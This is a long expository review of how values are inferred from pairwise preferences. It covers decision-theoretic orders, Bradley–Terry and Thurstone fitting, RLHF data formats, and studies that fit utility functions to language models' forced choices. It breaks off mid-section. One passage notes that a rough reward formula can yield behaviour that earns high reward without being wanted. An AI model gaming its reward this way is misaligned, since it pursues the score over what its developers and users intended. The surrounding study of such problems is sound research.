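# Inferring Value Systems from Qualitative Preferences When Their True Structure Is Unknown

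## What it means to infer values from comparisons

Value inference is the attempt to learn what a person cares about, and how much, from what they choose or say. Much of the work starts from qualitative preferences, which are reports that one option is better than, worse than or as good as another, without a number. Philosophers and economists have theorized about what these reports can reveal, and AI developers collect large numbers of them to train language models. Any method of inferring values from these reports has to assume something about how the person's preferences are structured. This assumption is usually hard to check because the reports are often the only evidence.

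*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a driver choosing between two routes to the same place. One is a short trip through a congested city centre, and the other is a highway that takes slightly longer but burns much less fuel. If the driver picks the highway, an observer sees only that choice. The choice presumably reflects a ranking that puts the highway above the city road and also covers routes nobody has asked about. The driver's values, here efficiency and sustainability, explain why the highway ranks higher. A person's value system is the ranking that results from the importance they give to each value.

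An observer can go wrong at either step. If the driver misread the map, the answer doesn't match the ranking. The observer can also get the ranking right but the explanation wrong, since someone who hates stop-and-go traffic and has never thought about fuel would take the highway too.

Inferring values from real choices also requires assumptions. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,492 choices from 388 people in Switzerland, who each picked between two train routes nine times. The researchers took each pick to mean that the traveller ranked the chosen route higher, and they assumed that three values (time, cost and comfort) guided the ranking. They chose these values themselves rather than inferring them from the travellers' answers.

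### Rankings and numbers

Decision theorists build a ranking from a single relation, "at least as good as". The driver prefers A to B when A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. When each is at least as good as the other, the driver is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out two conditions that the relation may or may not meet:

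- Completeness: of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

A preference relation that is complete and transitive is a weak order, which is a ranking that allows ties. A partial order is also transitive but can leave some pairs unranked. The options in an unranked pair are incomparable rather than tied, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

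Completeness looks reasonable for a set of investment portfolios, but much less so when someone has to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Its plausibility also depends on what a preference is, and disciplines differ on that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes. Many economists identify preference with choice. Completeness then follows automatically, since a person who has to press one of two buttons will press one. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and people can choose without having reached a judgement. Everyday decisions don't require a complete ranking either, as an older version of the same entry points out. A traveller picking one of five routes needs to know that one of them beats the other four, and can leave the remaining six comparisons unmade.

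Now give the driver a third route, along the coast, and suppose the highway ranks first, the city road second and the coast road last. To turn this into numbers, count for each route how many of the three it is at least as good as, itself included. The coast road gets 1, the city road 2 and the highway 3, so a better route always has a higher number. If the driver were indifferent between the highway and the city road, both would get 3 and the coast road would still get 1. An assignment of numbers like this is a utility function. (A reward function does the same for steps of behaviour.)

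The counting works for any weak order on a finite set. If A is at least as good as B, transitivity guarantees that A is also at least as good as everything in B's tally, so A's count can't be smaller. If A is strictly better, its count is larger by at least one, because A belongs to its own tally but not to B's. Completeness ensures that these two cases cover every pair. If either condition fails, no such numbers exist. If a driver ranked the three routes in a circle, each route's number would have to be larger than itself. If a driver left two routes unranked, any numbers assigned to them would imply a preference or indifference, and the driver has neither.

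The restriction to finite sets also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* describes lexicographic preferences, which give one good absolute priority and use a second only to break ties. For example, a driver might always take the faster route, however small the gain, and consider fuel only when the times are equal. The economist Gérard Debreu showed that if time and fuel can take any value on a continuous scale, no standard utility function represents a ranking like this, even though it is complete.

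Infinitely many other sets of numbers represent the driver's ranking as well as 1, 2 and 3 do, such as 1, 2 and 100, or −7, 0 and 0.01. Any increasing transformation, meaning any change to the numbers that keeps their order, gives another such set. These numbers are ordinal, which means they carry information only about order, so averaging them gives nonsense. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory gives an example with two gambles at even odds. The first yields options with utilities 2 and 4, and the second yields options with utilities 0 and 5, so their averages are 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5.

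Cardinal information also includes the size of the differences. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure these differences by asking about gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. An interviewer offers them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as prizes, then adjusts the odds until they find the two equally attractive. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. That places Bangkok at 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or at 4 if they are 1 and 5. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. The traveller never has to put a number on a holiday, but the method assumes that people value a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted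 by their chances.

Statisticians call a quantity identified when unlimited data of the given kind would leave only one possible answer. Suppose the driver answered every pairwise question about a finite set of routes without error. The answers would identify the ranking but not the utility numbers, because every increasing transformation of those numbers fits the same answers. They would not identify the driver's values either, because a driver who saves fuel and one who hates traffic can give identical answers to every question. More questions of the same kind would not resolve either problem. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer a reward function from observed behaviour, found early on that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept this limit and require only that the function they learn reproduces the person's ranking,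 whatever its numbers are.

### The kinds of report

People can do more than pick one of two options. They can rank a list, which gives several pairwise comparisons at once (six for four options). They can say two options are tied. They can also decline to choose, perhaps because they find the options incomparable, or because they are tired or can't make out what they are looking at.

How researchers record raters' answers affects what a model can learn from them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed raters pairs of short video clips. A rater could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or say they couldn't be compared. The researchers gave a preferred clip all the credit, split the credit evenly for a tie, and left every "unable to compare" out of the database, so the trained model learned nothing about any gaps in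 the raters' rankings. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) goes further and defines a comparison as better, worse or equal, so its notation has no symbol for a refusal.

Commercial rating scales vary. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so a rater who sees no difference must still choose one option. Both scales record roughly how much better an option is, which is a little cardinal information, but Anthropic's developers reduced the eight points to better-or-worse before training. Some researchers want to keep that detail. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reviews work in which graded comparisons outperformed strict two-way ones, along with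 methods that learn from labels such as "good", "okay" and "bad".

### Why AI developers turned to comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In a video game, the score can often serve as the reward. But nobody knows how to write a formula that measures how well an egg has been scrambled, to use an example from Christiano and colleagues, and a formula that only roughly captures the goal often leads to behaviour that earns a high reward without being what people wanted. One early remedy was to have people supply the numbers. In TAMER, a 2009 system, a human scored the program's actions as it went along. By 2011, other groups were experimenting with rankings, mostly on small problems.

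"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) applied learning from comparisons to much larger problems than earlier work had. Raters compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per answer. A neural network learned a reward function from their answers, assuming that the chance of picking a clip depends on the difference between the two clips' hidden scores (the Bradley–Terry model). At the same time, the program learned to maximise that reward. With 700 answers, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 answers, given in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward formula.

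The researchers used comparisons mainly because they had the impression, from working with raters, that people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. The experiment that set comparisons against scores did not test this, because a program that knew the true reward stood in for the human. Comparisons did much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, and neither format won consistently on Atari games. The standard justification therefore had less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests, and eight years later *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* still described the greater ease of comparing as something that researchers assume.

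From 2019 on, AI companies applied the method to language models for tasks such as summarising and following instructions, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Lambert adds that comparisons suit text well because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He describes the method as now one part of a longer training process, alongside newer techniques that reward answers a computer can check. Developers also use comparisons made by AI models, but outsiders don't know in what proportions.

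A single comparison can show which answer a person preferred without showing why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a survey of the method, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from several language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The person preferred the second answer. Accuracy is the obvious explanation, but the second answer was also longer and more careful, and the record doesn't show which of these qualities mattered.

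### From choices to named values

A reward function learned in this way gives scores without naming the values behind them. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides the work of inferring those values into three tasks. The first is identification, which here means finding the values relevant in a given context and is unrelated to the statistical term. The second is estimating how each person prioritises those values. The third is aggregation, which combines the individual priorities into a consensus for the group.

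According to Liscio and colleagues, questionnaires about values often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't reflect what people do. Values are only implicit in choices, so the group would also use the reasons people give for their choices. Context adds a further difficulty, because someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic.

The tasks also depend on one another. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, who takes part in an online consultation about COVID-19 rules and whose estimated priorities differ noticeably from those of society as a whole. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, or the system may have misread her behaviour or combined everyone's priorities badly. Or there may be no error, and Amber simply disagrees with most people. Because the mismatch alone isn't enough to tell which explanation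 is right, Liscio and colleagues propose that a software agent ask her concrete questions, such as why she voted for a particular measure.

A further task is learning what a value means in a particular setting. This meaning, called the value's grounding, consists of how well each option serves the value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of fairness, which can mean balanced give and take in one context and an equal division of the workload in another. They first learn the grounding from examples of which option serves a value better, then estimate how much the value matters to each person. With the Swiss trains, time and cost were easy to ground. For comfort, they counted a route as better when it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of cases where a route had only one of these advantages, they left the ranking to the model.

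Developers often settle such questions by their own interpretation, and they find little help in the literature. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers on aligning AI with human values in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They found that some papers never defined that goal, and that the definitions in the others varied and were often shallow. Even the word "value" is ambiguous. In reinforcement learning, as Lambert points out, it means a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it means a moral or ethical principle.

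### Where the methods disagree

Researchers hold five competing views of what lies behind a person's answers. The most widely used in AI training is that the person has a single complete ranking and inconsistent answers are noise around it. Researchers who want named values usually add that the ranking is a weighted sum of those values, so the task is to find the weights. Those who reject completeness say that some options have no ranking relative to each other, and that a faithful method must leave those options unranked against each other. Others reject transitivity and say that preferences can run in a circle without the person having made a mistake. Finally, some argue that choices alone never reveal values, whatever form the preferences take, because the same choices fit many combinations of goals, beliefs and errors.

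Inferring values from comparisons raises four questions. Can comparisons show how much of one value a person would give up for another, or does that require numbers? When someone's answers contradict each other, is the cause an error, a conflict between values or a change of mind? Can one ranking represent many people? How should a method work when the true structure of the values is unknown?

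## The view that noisy answers hide one complete ranking

A driver who chooses between the highway and the city road on a hundred mornings might take the highway 73 times, even if nothing about the two routes has changed. If each choice shows which route the driver ranks higher, no ranking fits all hundred. The usual response is to assume that each route has a fixed hidden score, that the scores put all the routes in a complete order, and that each choice is a slightly unreliable reading of those scores.

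The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927. He supposed that the impression an object makes on a person varies from moment to moment, in a bell curve around a fixed average, and that the person picks whichever object makes the stronger impression at the time. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the assumption that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives ranking, recommendation systems and language model training as some of the current uses of such methods.

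### The case for noise

People sometimes misread questions, get tired or press the wrong button, so the quick answers in Christiano and colleagues' experiments very likely contain some mistakes. A theory that attributes every contradiction to the structure of a person's values, such as a cycle or a gap in the ranking, can't account for these mistakes.

Errors in other kinds of judgement also fall where the noise view would put them. Someone comparing two parcels by hand will seldom get one kilogram against two wrong, but will often get 1,000 grams against 1,010 wrong. If preferences work the same way, contradictions are useful, because they mark the pairs whose scores lie close together. (Whether the frequency of a choice really measures the strength of a preference is disputed.)

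Scores also leave far fewer numbers to estimate. Five hundred options make 124,750 pairs, and without any assumption about structure a researcher would need a separate probability for each. With scores, 499 numbers are enough, because one option can serve as the zero point. A few thousand answers then yield predictions for all the pairs not asked about. Those predictions can turn out wrong, so the assumption is testable.

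The view combines the claim that the person has a stable, complete ranking with the claim that the chance of an error depends only on the gap between two options' scores. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, but a test of the formula tests both at once.

### From odds to scores

Bradley and Terry's formula follows from a rule about odds. If the driver takes the highway over the city road 73% of the time, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7. Suppose that odds multiply along a chain, so that the odds of highway over coast road equal the odds of highway over city road times the odds of city road over coast road. Now use the coast road as a yardstick and give it a strength of 1. Give every other route a strength equal to its odds against the coast road. Under the multiplication rule, the odds of any route A over any route B must then equal a/b, the ratio of their strengths.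 Converting odds back into a probability gives the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = a / (a + b)

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the strength, which they call the score. If s(A) stands for ln a, the ratio becomes a difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(A) − s(B)]))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen over the other. The higher-scored option has a 73% probability of being chosen when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

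Thurstone's model uses a slightly different curve, written Φ, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point:

P(A over B) = Φ([μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[σ²(A) + σ²(B)])

Here μ is the average impression an option makes and σ² measures how much the impressions vary. If every option varies equally, the two models make nearly the same predictions. Thurstone's model is more flexible when each option has its own variance. An option whose impressions vary a lot from day to day will then more often beat options with a higher average and lose to options with a lower one.

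The multiplication rule is testable. Suppose the driver chooses the highway over the city road 73% of the time, and the city road over the coast road equally often. The odds of each choice are 2.7, so the odds of highway over coast road should be 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3, a probability of 88%. If the driver takes the highway over the coast road only 60% of the time, over enough mornings to rule out chance, no set of scores fits. The two 73% figures put the highway about two points above the coast road, while the 60% figure puts it 0.4 points above.

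That result is still compatible with a complete ranking. More often than not, the driver chooses the highway over the city road, the city road over the coast road, and the highway over the coast road. The driver might have that order in mind but find the highway and the coast road hard to compare, because one is quick and the other is beautiful. The result contradicts the assumption that errors depend only on the gap between scores. A poor Bradley–Terry fit is therefore weaker evidence against a complete ranking than it looks.

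### Fitting the scores

To find the scores, researchers look for the set that makes the recorded answers most probable. The probability of the whole record, called the likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Since products of thousands of small numbers are awkward, computers add up logarithms instead, and minimise

loss = − sum over all answers of ln P(winner over loser)

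A simple way to do this goes as follows:

1. Set every score to zero, so that every predicted probability is 50%.
2. Take an answer and compute the probability that the current scores give to the option the person chose.
3. Raise the winner's score and lower the loser's, both in proportion to how far that probability falls short of 100%.
4. Go through the answers again and again, in small steps, until the upward and downward pushes cancel out.

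With only the highway and the city road, the pushes cancel when the gap reaches about 1. The model then gives the highway a 73% chance of winning, so each highway win widens the gap by 0.27 of a step and each city road win narrows it by 0.73 of a step. These balance because the highway wins 73 times for every 27 losses. With more options, the process stops when every option's expected number of wins matches its actual number.

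The procedure breaks down if one option never loses, because raising that option's score always improves the fit. The score then grows without limit unless the researcher adds a constraint.

A reward model for a language model uses the same loss. A neural network computes the score from a prompt and a response, replacing the table with one score per option, so it can also score responses that no rater has seen. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), describes later methods that keep the formula but change other parts of the training procedure. Direct preference optimization, for example, has no separate reward model and scores a response by how much more likely the language model has become to produce it since training began. Four of the seven methods that the survey compares use Bradley–Terry. One of the others, identity preference optimization, sets a fixed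 target for the gap between the winner's and loser's scores, partly because direct preference optimization tends to overfit when raters always give the same answer.

Such wide use shows that the formula is practical, not that it is true. Raheja and Pochhi state that people violate its assumptions, both because preferences are sometimes circular and because raters differ from one another. The formula does not distinguish one driver who takes the highway on 73 mornings out of 100 from 100 drivers of whom 73 always take it.

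### What a fit recovers when no scores exist

Most theoretical results on Bradley–Terry models assume that true scores exist and describe how quickly the fitted scores approach them. Pukdee and colleagues instead study how often one response beats another in the data, whatever process produced those frequencies. The data is a long list of records, each with a context, a winner and a loser.

They first prove when scores exist. Suppose h assigns one positive number to each response in a given context. A Bradley–Terry model reproduces the data exactly if and only if some such h makes h(y)/h(z) equal to how often y beats z divided by how often z beats y, for every pair y and z. This is the odds rule again, and the driver's 73%, 73% and 60% violate it.

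Their next result applies to datasets built from a pile of good responses and a pile of bad ones, where a developer makes each record by independently drawing one response from each pile. Preferences in such a dataset always satisfy Bradley–Terry. A response's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the good pile to its frequency in the bad pile, so a response that is four times as common in the good pile scores ln 4, or about 1.4. Conversely, any preferences that satisfy Bradley–Terry could have come from two such piles.

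Developers can use this result as a rough diagnostic. If someone creates winners by editing losers, the two are no longer independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may then be the wrong one. The two piles also yield a perfect fit even if nobody involved has a hidden score for anything. A good fit therefore describes a pattern in the records, and inferring a stable ranking in someone's head requires a further argument.

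When the ratio condition fails, the fitting procedure still returns scores, and they may look normal. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores belong to the closest Bradley–Terry model. More exactly, the training loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The divergence measures how far the predicted probability for a pair is from the real one.

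Because of that weighting, what counts as "closest" depends on the questionnaire. The driver's case can be worked out by hand, since expected wins must match actual wins. The three fits below vary only the mix of questions, while the driver's behavior stays the same.

| | Highway over city | City over coast | Highway over coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's actual choices | 73% | 73% | 60% |
| Fit, all pairs asked equally often | 61% | 61% | 72% |
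| Fit, highway–coast asked ten times as often as the others | 56% | 56% | 62% |
| Fit, highway–coast asked a tenth as often as the others | 70% | 70% | 85% |

With equal questioning, the fit misses all three real figures by about twelve points. The fit keeps the routes in the same order in every row, but if one number changed, so that the driver took the coast road over the highway 60% of the time, the order would depend on how often the interviewer asked about each pair. If the interviewer asked about all pairs equally often, the fit would rank the highway first and the coast road last. If the interviewer asked about the highway and the coast road ten times as often as about the other pairs, the fit would rank the coast road first and the highway last, so an analyst who saw only the scores would report the opposite ranking for the same driver.

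When people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, collecting more answers brings the fitted model closer to the best Bradley–Terry approximation, but its predictions remain wrong. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with two artificial datasets that share the same closest Bradley–Terry model, only one of which follows the formula. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores came close to that model's scores in both datasets. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points where the formula held and 6.6 points where it didn't.

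### How many comparisons, and between what

Even when scores exist, they can be learned faster from some datasets than from others. One of the two factors Pukdee and colleagues identify is the margin, the gap between two options' true scores. If the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the gap itself, the two options are still ranked correctly, so a wider gap allows a larger error.

The other factor is connectivity. Suppose a survey compares ten restaurants in Paris with each other and ten in Tokyo with each other, but includes only one question that compares a Paris restaurant with a Tokyo one. The ranking within each city may be excellent, but the relation between the two rankings depends on that one question. Without it, the data would not show how restaurants in one city compare with those in the other. For a plain list of items, the measure of connectivity comes from network theory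 and reflects how easily the network of comparisons would split into separate pieces. Pukdee and colleagues extend this measure to neural networks and prove that the guaranteed accuracy rises with both connectivity and the share of pairs with wide margins.

Their simulations with sixteen items mostly agree with the theory. Spreading the scores out evenly, without changing their order, improved accuracy, especially when there were few comparisons. Results were reliably poor when the data were poorly connected, and could still be poor when the data were well connected. Choosing comparisons to improve connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

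They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Two datasets that concentrate on safety had fairly large margins but weak connections to the test questions, and their models got 74% and 75% right. SHP had smaller margins and the best connections, and its model got 78%. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own data did best, at 82%. This ordering fits the theory, but it comes from only four datasets. Another reward model also supplied the correct answers, so the percentages measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

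### Scores for the choices of language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the noise view to AI systems by testing whether the choices of each of 23 language models fit a single utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed the model two outcomes at a time and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

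Mazeika and colleagues asked a model each question twenty times, ten times with the outcomes in each order. Asking about every pair would have been expensive, so they used 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total. A program started with random pairs, then repeatedly fitted a Thurstone model and chose new pairs whose estimated scores were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. The final Thurstone model had 1,000 parameters, an average and a variance for each outcome. They tested it on randomly chosen pairs that were not used to fit it.

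The scores for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted its more frequent choice on 92.0% of the test pairs. The same procedure got 50.3% on answers chosen by coin flip. More capable models' answers generally fit the scores better, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities with a simple calculation on a large model's internal activity. They concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

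These numbers are good evidence that the answers follow an approximate order, since random answers would almost never line up so well across 500 outcomes. But a ranking with some gaps, or with a few cycles among similar options, would also score far above 50%, particularly since many random pairs are lopsided, such as an asteroid against a kayak. The 92% figure measures only whether the prediction falls on the right side of 50%, so it supports a ranking but leaves the rule about errors largely untested.

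The best-known findings depend on more than a ranking. To compare how much a model values different groups, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, a × ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N people from each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because the curve is logarithmic, a modest shift in one country's curve can multiply this exchange rate several times. If two countries have the same a, for example, the rate equals e raised to the difference in b divided by a.

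### Wording, neutral answers and order

To test whether the utilities depended on phrasing, Mazeika and colleagues repeated the procedure for GPT-4o and a smaller version of it in seven languages, with typing errors, with reworded questions, with labels other than A and B, and after long passages of software code. The utilities correlated strongly across all these variations, which suggests that the broad order is stable. But a correlation across very different outcomes can stay high even when closely ranked outcomes, such as lives in two countries, swap places. They also acknowledge that the prompt sets no shared baseline. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured, for instance, may assign little value to news of a cure.

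Other studies found more sensitivity when they changed the format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five language models 180 survey questions and varied only the order of the response scale, or whether the model answered with a number or with words. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between human respondents in different countries. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that harmless-looking changes to a prompt strengthen or weaken a model's tendencies, such as favouring the option in a particular position, usually for no reason the researchers could find.

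Khan and colleagues also tested the exchange rates directly by asking GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from the same eleven countries, in every pairing and in both directions. On a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way, the model favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When a five-point scale offered "No preference" as the middle option, the model chose it for every pair.

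This result damages the claim that GPT-4o has a settled ranking of nationalities but doesn't quite refute it. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Training could have taught the model to answer neutrally despite a real preference, or the forced choice could produce a preference the model doesn't otherwise have. Khan and colleagues tested one model on this point and averaged ratings instead of computing exchange rates. Their result does establish that the forced format removes the answer that would distinguish a tie from a weak preference.

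A model's answer can also depend on the order of the options. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first, labeled "A". It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into 50–50, which made the utilities fit much better across many models.

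The car example is persuasive up to a point, since a model that only followed position would never have switched. The better fit is weaker evidence, because averaging would improve it whenever position affects the answers, whether or not the model is indifferent. A slight preference for the car would also come out as 50–50 if a strong habit of answering "A" overrode it, and so would a pair that the model doesn't rank at all. This habit can be very strong. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67% of the time. They removed the bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt. The benchmark's literature review describes the size of such biases as well established but their direction as disputed.

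Later studies have kept the method and changed the sampling. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asked about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each. Its results therefore don't depend on which pairs a program selects, but the number of questions grows with the square of the number of options. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven newer models. As a basic sanity check, it tested whether saving more members of the same religion, species or country had higher utility, and it nearly always did. The study counted any reply that wasn't clearly "A" or "B" as half a vote for each option, so a refusal was recorded as a tie.

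Numerical answers have been less consistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had language models judge how much a person would pay for various items. If the judgements came from one utility function, the difference between the prices of two items should match the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The two amounts differed so much that no single utility function could represent the judgements faithfully. A model's choices can thus fit one ranking quite well even when its stated amounts fit no common scale. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between fitted utilities and behaviour, so even consistent forced choices may be a poor guide to what a model will work for.

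## The view that a ranking is built from weighted values

A Bradley–Terry score can rank the highway above the city road, but it doesn't show why the driver prefers the highway. To explain the order, researchers usually assume that each score is a sum. They measure how well a route serves each of the driver's values, multiply each measurement by a value weight, which is a number for how much that value matters to the driver, and add up the results.

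### Why name the values

Knowing the reasons behind a choice helps an observer predict later choices when circumstances change. An observer who knows that the highway won because of fuel can predict that the city road may win once the driver buys an electric car. An observer who has only the scores must collect new choices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that an AI system with a separate reward for each value can recognise those values and respect them under varying conditions.

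A single score also hides where people agree and where they differ. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give each user a set of weights and split it into a part that the whole population shares and a personal remainder. The method recovered personal differences they had planted in artificial data, and they then applied it to PRISM and a second set of real feedback.

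*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects more broadly that training on one score treats complex moral judgements as if they lay on a single scale. It argues that, in practice, pushing a model towards safety often makes it less helpful or worse at reasoning. It describes the weighted sum as the first attempt at a remedy. This is only a partial remedy because a weighted sum still produces one number, but anyone can inspect and change the weights.

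Some developers look for components without naming any values first. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks a reward model's internal activity into many features, each with a weight that a developer can adjust. *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026) points out that such models often use the same weights in every context, and that the components found by some other methods don't always mean anything to people. The study of single agents by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoids the second problem by starting from a list of named values and learning the rest.

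### The driver's weights

A value on that list is at first only a label. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give it a meaning with an alignment function, A, which assigns every option a number that is higher the better the option serves the value. The grounding is the full set of these functions, one for each value. A person's value system is a weak order over the options, and a further function represents it by turning each option's alignment numbers into a single score. This function could take any form, but for their algorithms the researchers assume a weighted sum:

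score(e) = w₁ × A₁(e) + w₂ × A₂(e) + … + wₘ × Aₘ(e)

Here e is an option and m is the number of values. No weight is negative, so the model cannot represent someone who would rather act against a value. Only the proportions between weights affect the ranking, so weights of 2 and 1 give the same ranking as 2/3 and 1/3. The researchers usually scale the weights to add up to 1.

In their example, the driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1. The alignment numbers are negative because time and fuel count against a route. The lower half of the table shows the same two routes with fuel measured in a unit four times as large, such as gallons instead of quarts.

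| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Score with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City road | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| City road, larger fuel unit | −1.8 | −0.5 | −4.1 |
| Highway, larger fuel unit | −2.1 | −0.3 | −4.5 |

In the original units, the highway ranks above the city road. It scores 0.3 lower on efficiency, which counts double, but 0.8 higher on sustainability. In the larger unit, its sustainability advantage is only 0.2, so the city road ranks higher.

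The routes and the driver have not changed, but the weight on sustainability has to rise from 1 to 4 to restore the original ranking. By these weights, efficiency was twice as important as sustainability and is now half as important. Each description is correct, but only in its own units. The rate of exchange stays the same, because the driver will still accept one more unit of time to save more than two quarts (half a gallon) of fuel.

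Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result depends on the units. A common precaution is to divide all the scores for a value by the worst score on the list, so that each value's scores run from 0 to −1. With the two routes above, weights of 2 and 1 then still favour the highway. But suppose we add a mountain road that takes no longer than the highway and burns four times as much fuel as the city road. The fuel scores of the other two routes shrink to a quarter, and the city road overtakes the highway, even though the driver would never consider the mountain road.

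Ranking the routes on each value separately doesn't supply the missing units. In both halves of the table, the city road is more efficient and the highway is more sustainable, so the answer to "Which route is greener?" is the same in quarts and in gallons. For any two positive weights, some scores consistent with both rankings make the highway rank first overall, and others make the city road rank first.

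### Learning what each value means

The method therefore has to learn how far apart the options are on each value as well as their order. Watching someone who acts on a single value wouldn't be enough, because a person who always picks option a over b and c reveals nothing about how b compares with c.

Instead, experts compare pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of actions such as whole car trips, on one value at a time. They give each pair a grade, y, between 0 and 1 that follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the two trips' alignments as the scores. The grade is a fixed measure of how much better the first trip is, not the chance that the expert picks it. The city road leads by 0.3 on efficiency, which gives a grade of 0.57. The highway leads by 0.8 on sustainability, which gives 0.69, or 0.55 in the larger fuel unit. The data therefore depend on the choice of unit, which they wouldn't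 if experts only said which trip was better.

A neural network assigns a reward to each step of a trip, such as a stretch of road, and adds up the rewards over the whole trip. From the totals for two trips it computes its own grade, p. Training adjusts the network to minimise

loss = − average of [y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

which is smallest when p equals y for every pair. Since ln(y / (1 − y)) is exactly the difference between the two trips' alignments, perfect grades determine every difference that the experts graded. If a chain of comparisons links all the trips, only one constant remains free for each value, and adding a constant to every trip's score changes no ranking. Multiplying the scores for all values by one common factor is harmless too. Multiplying each value's scores by a different factor is not, because that is the switch from quarts to gallons again.

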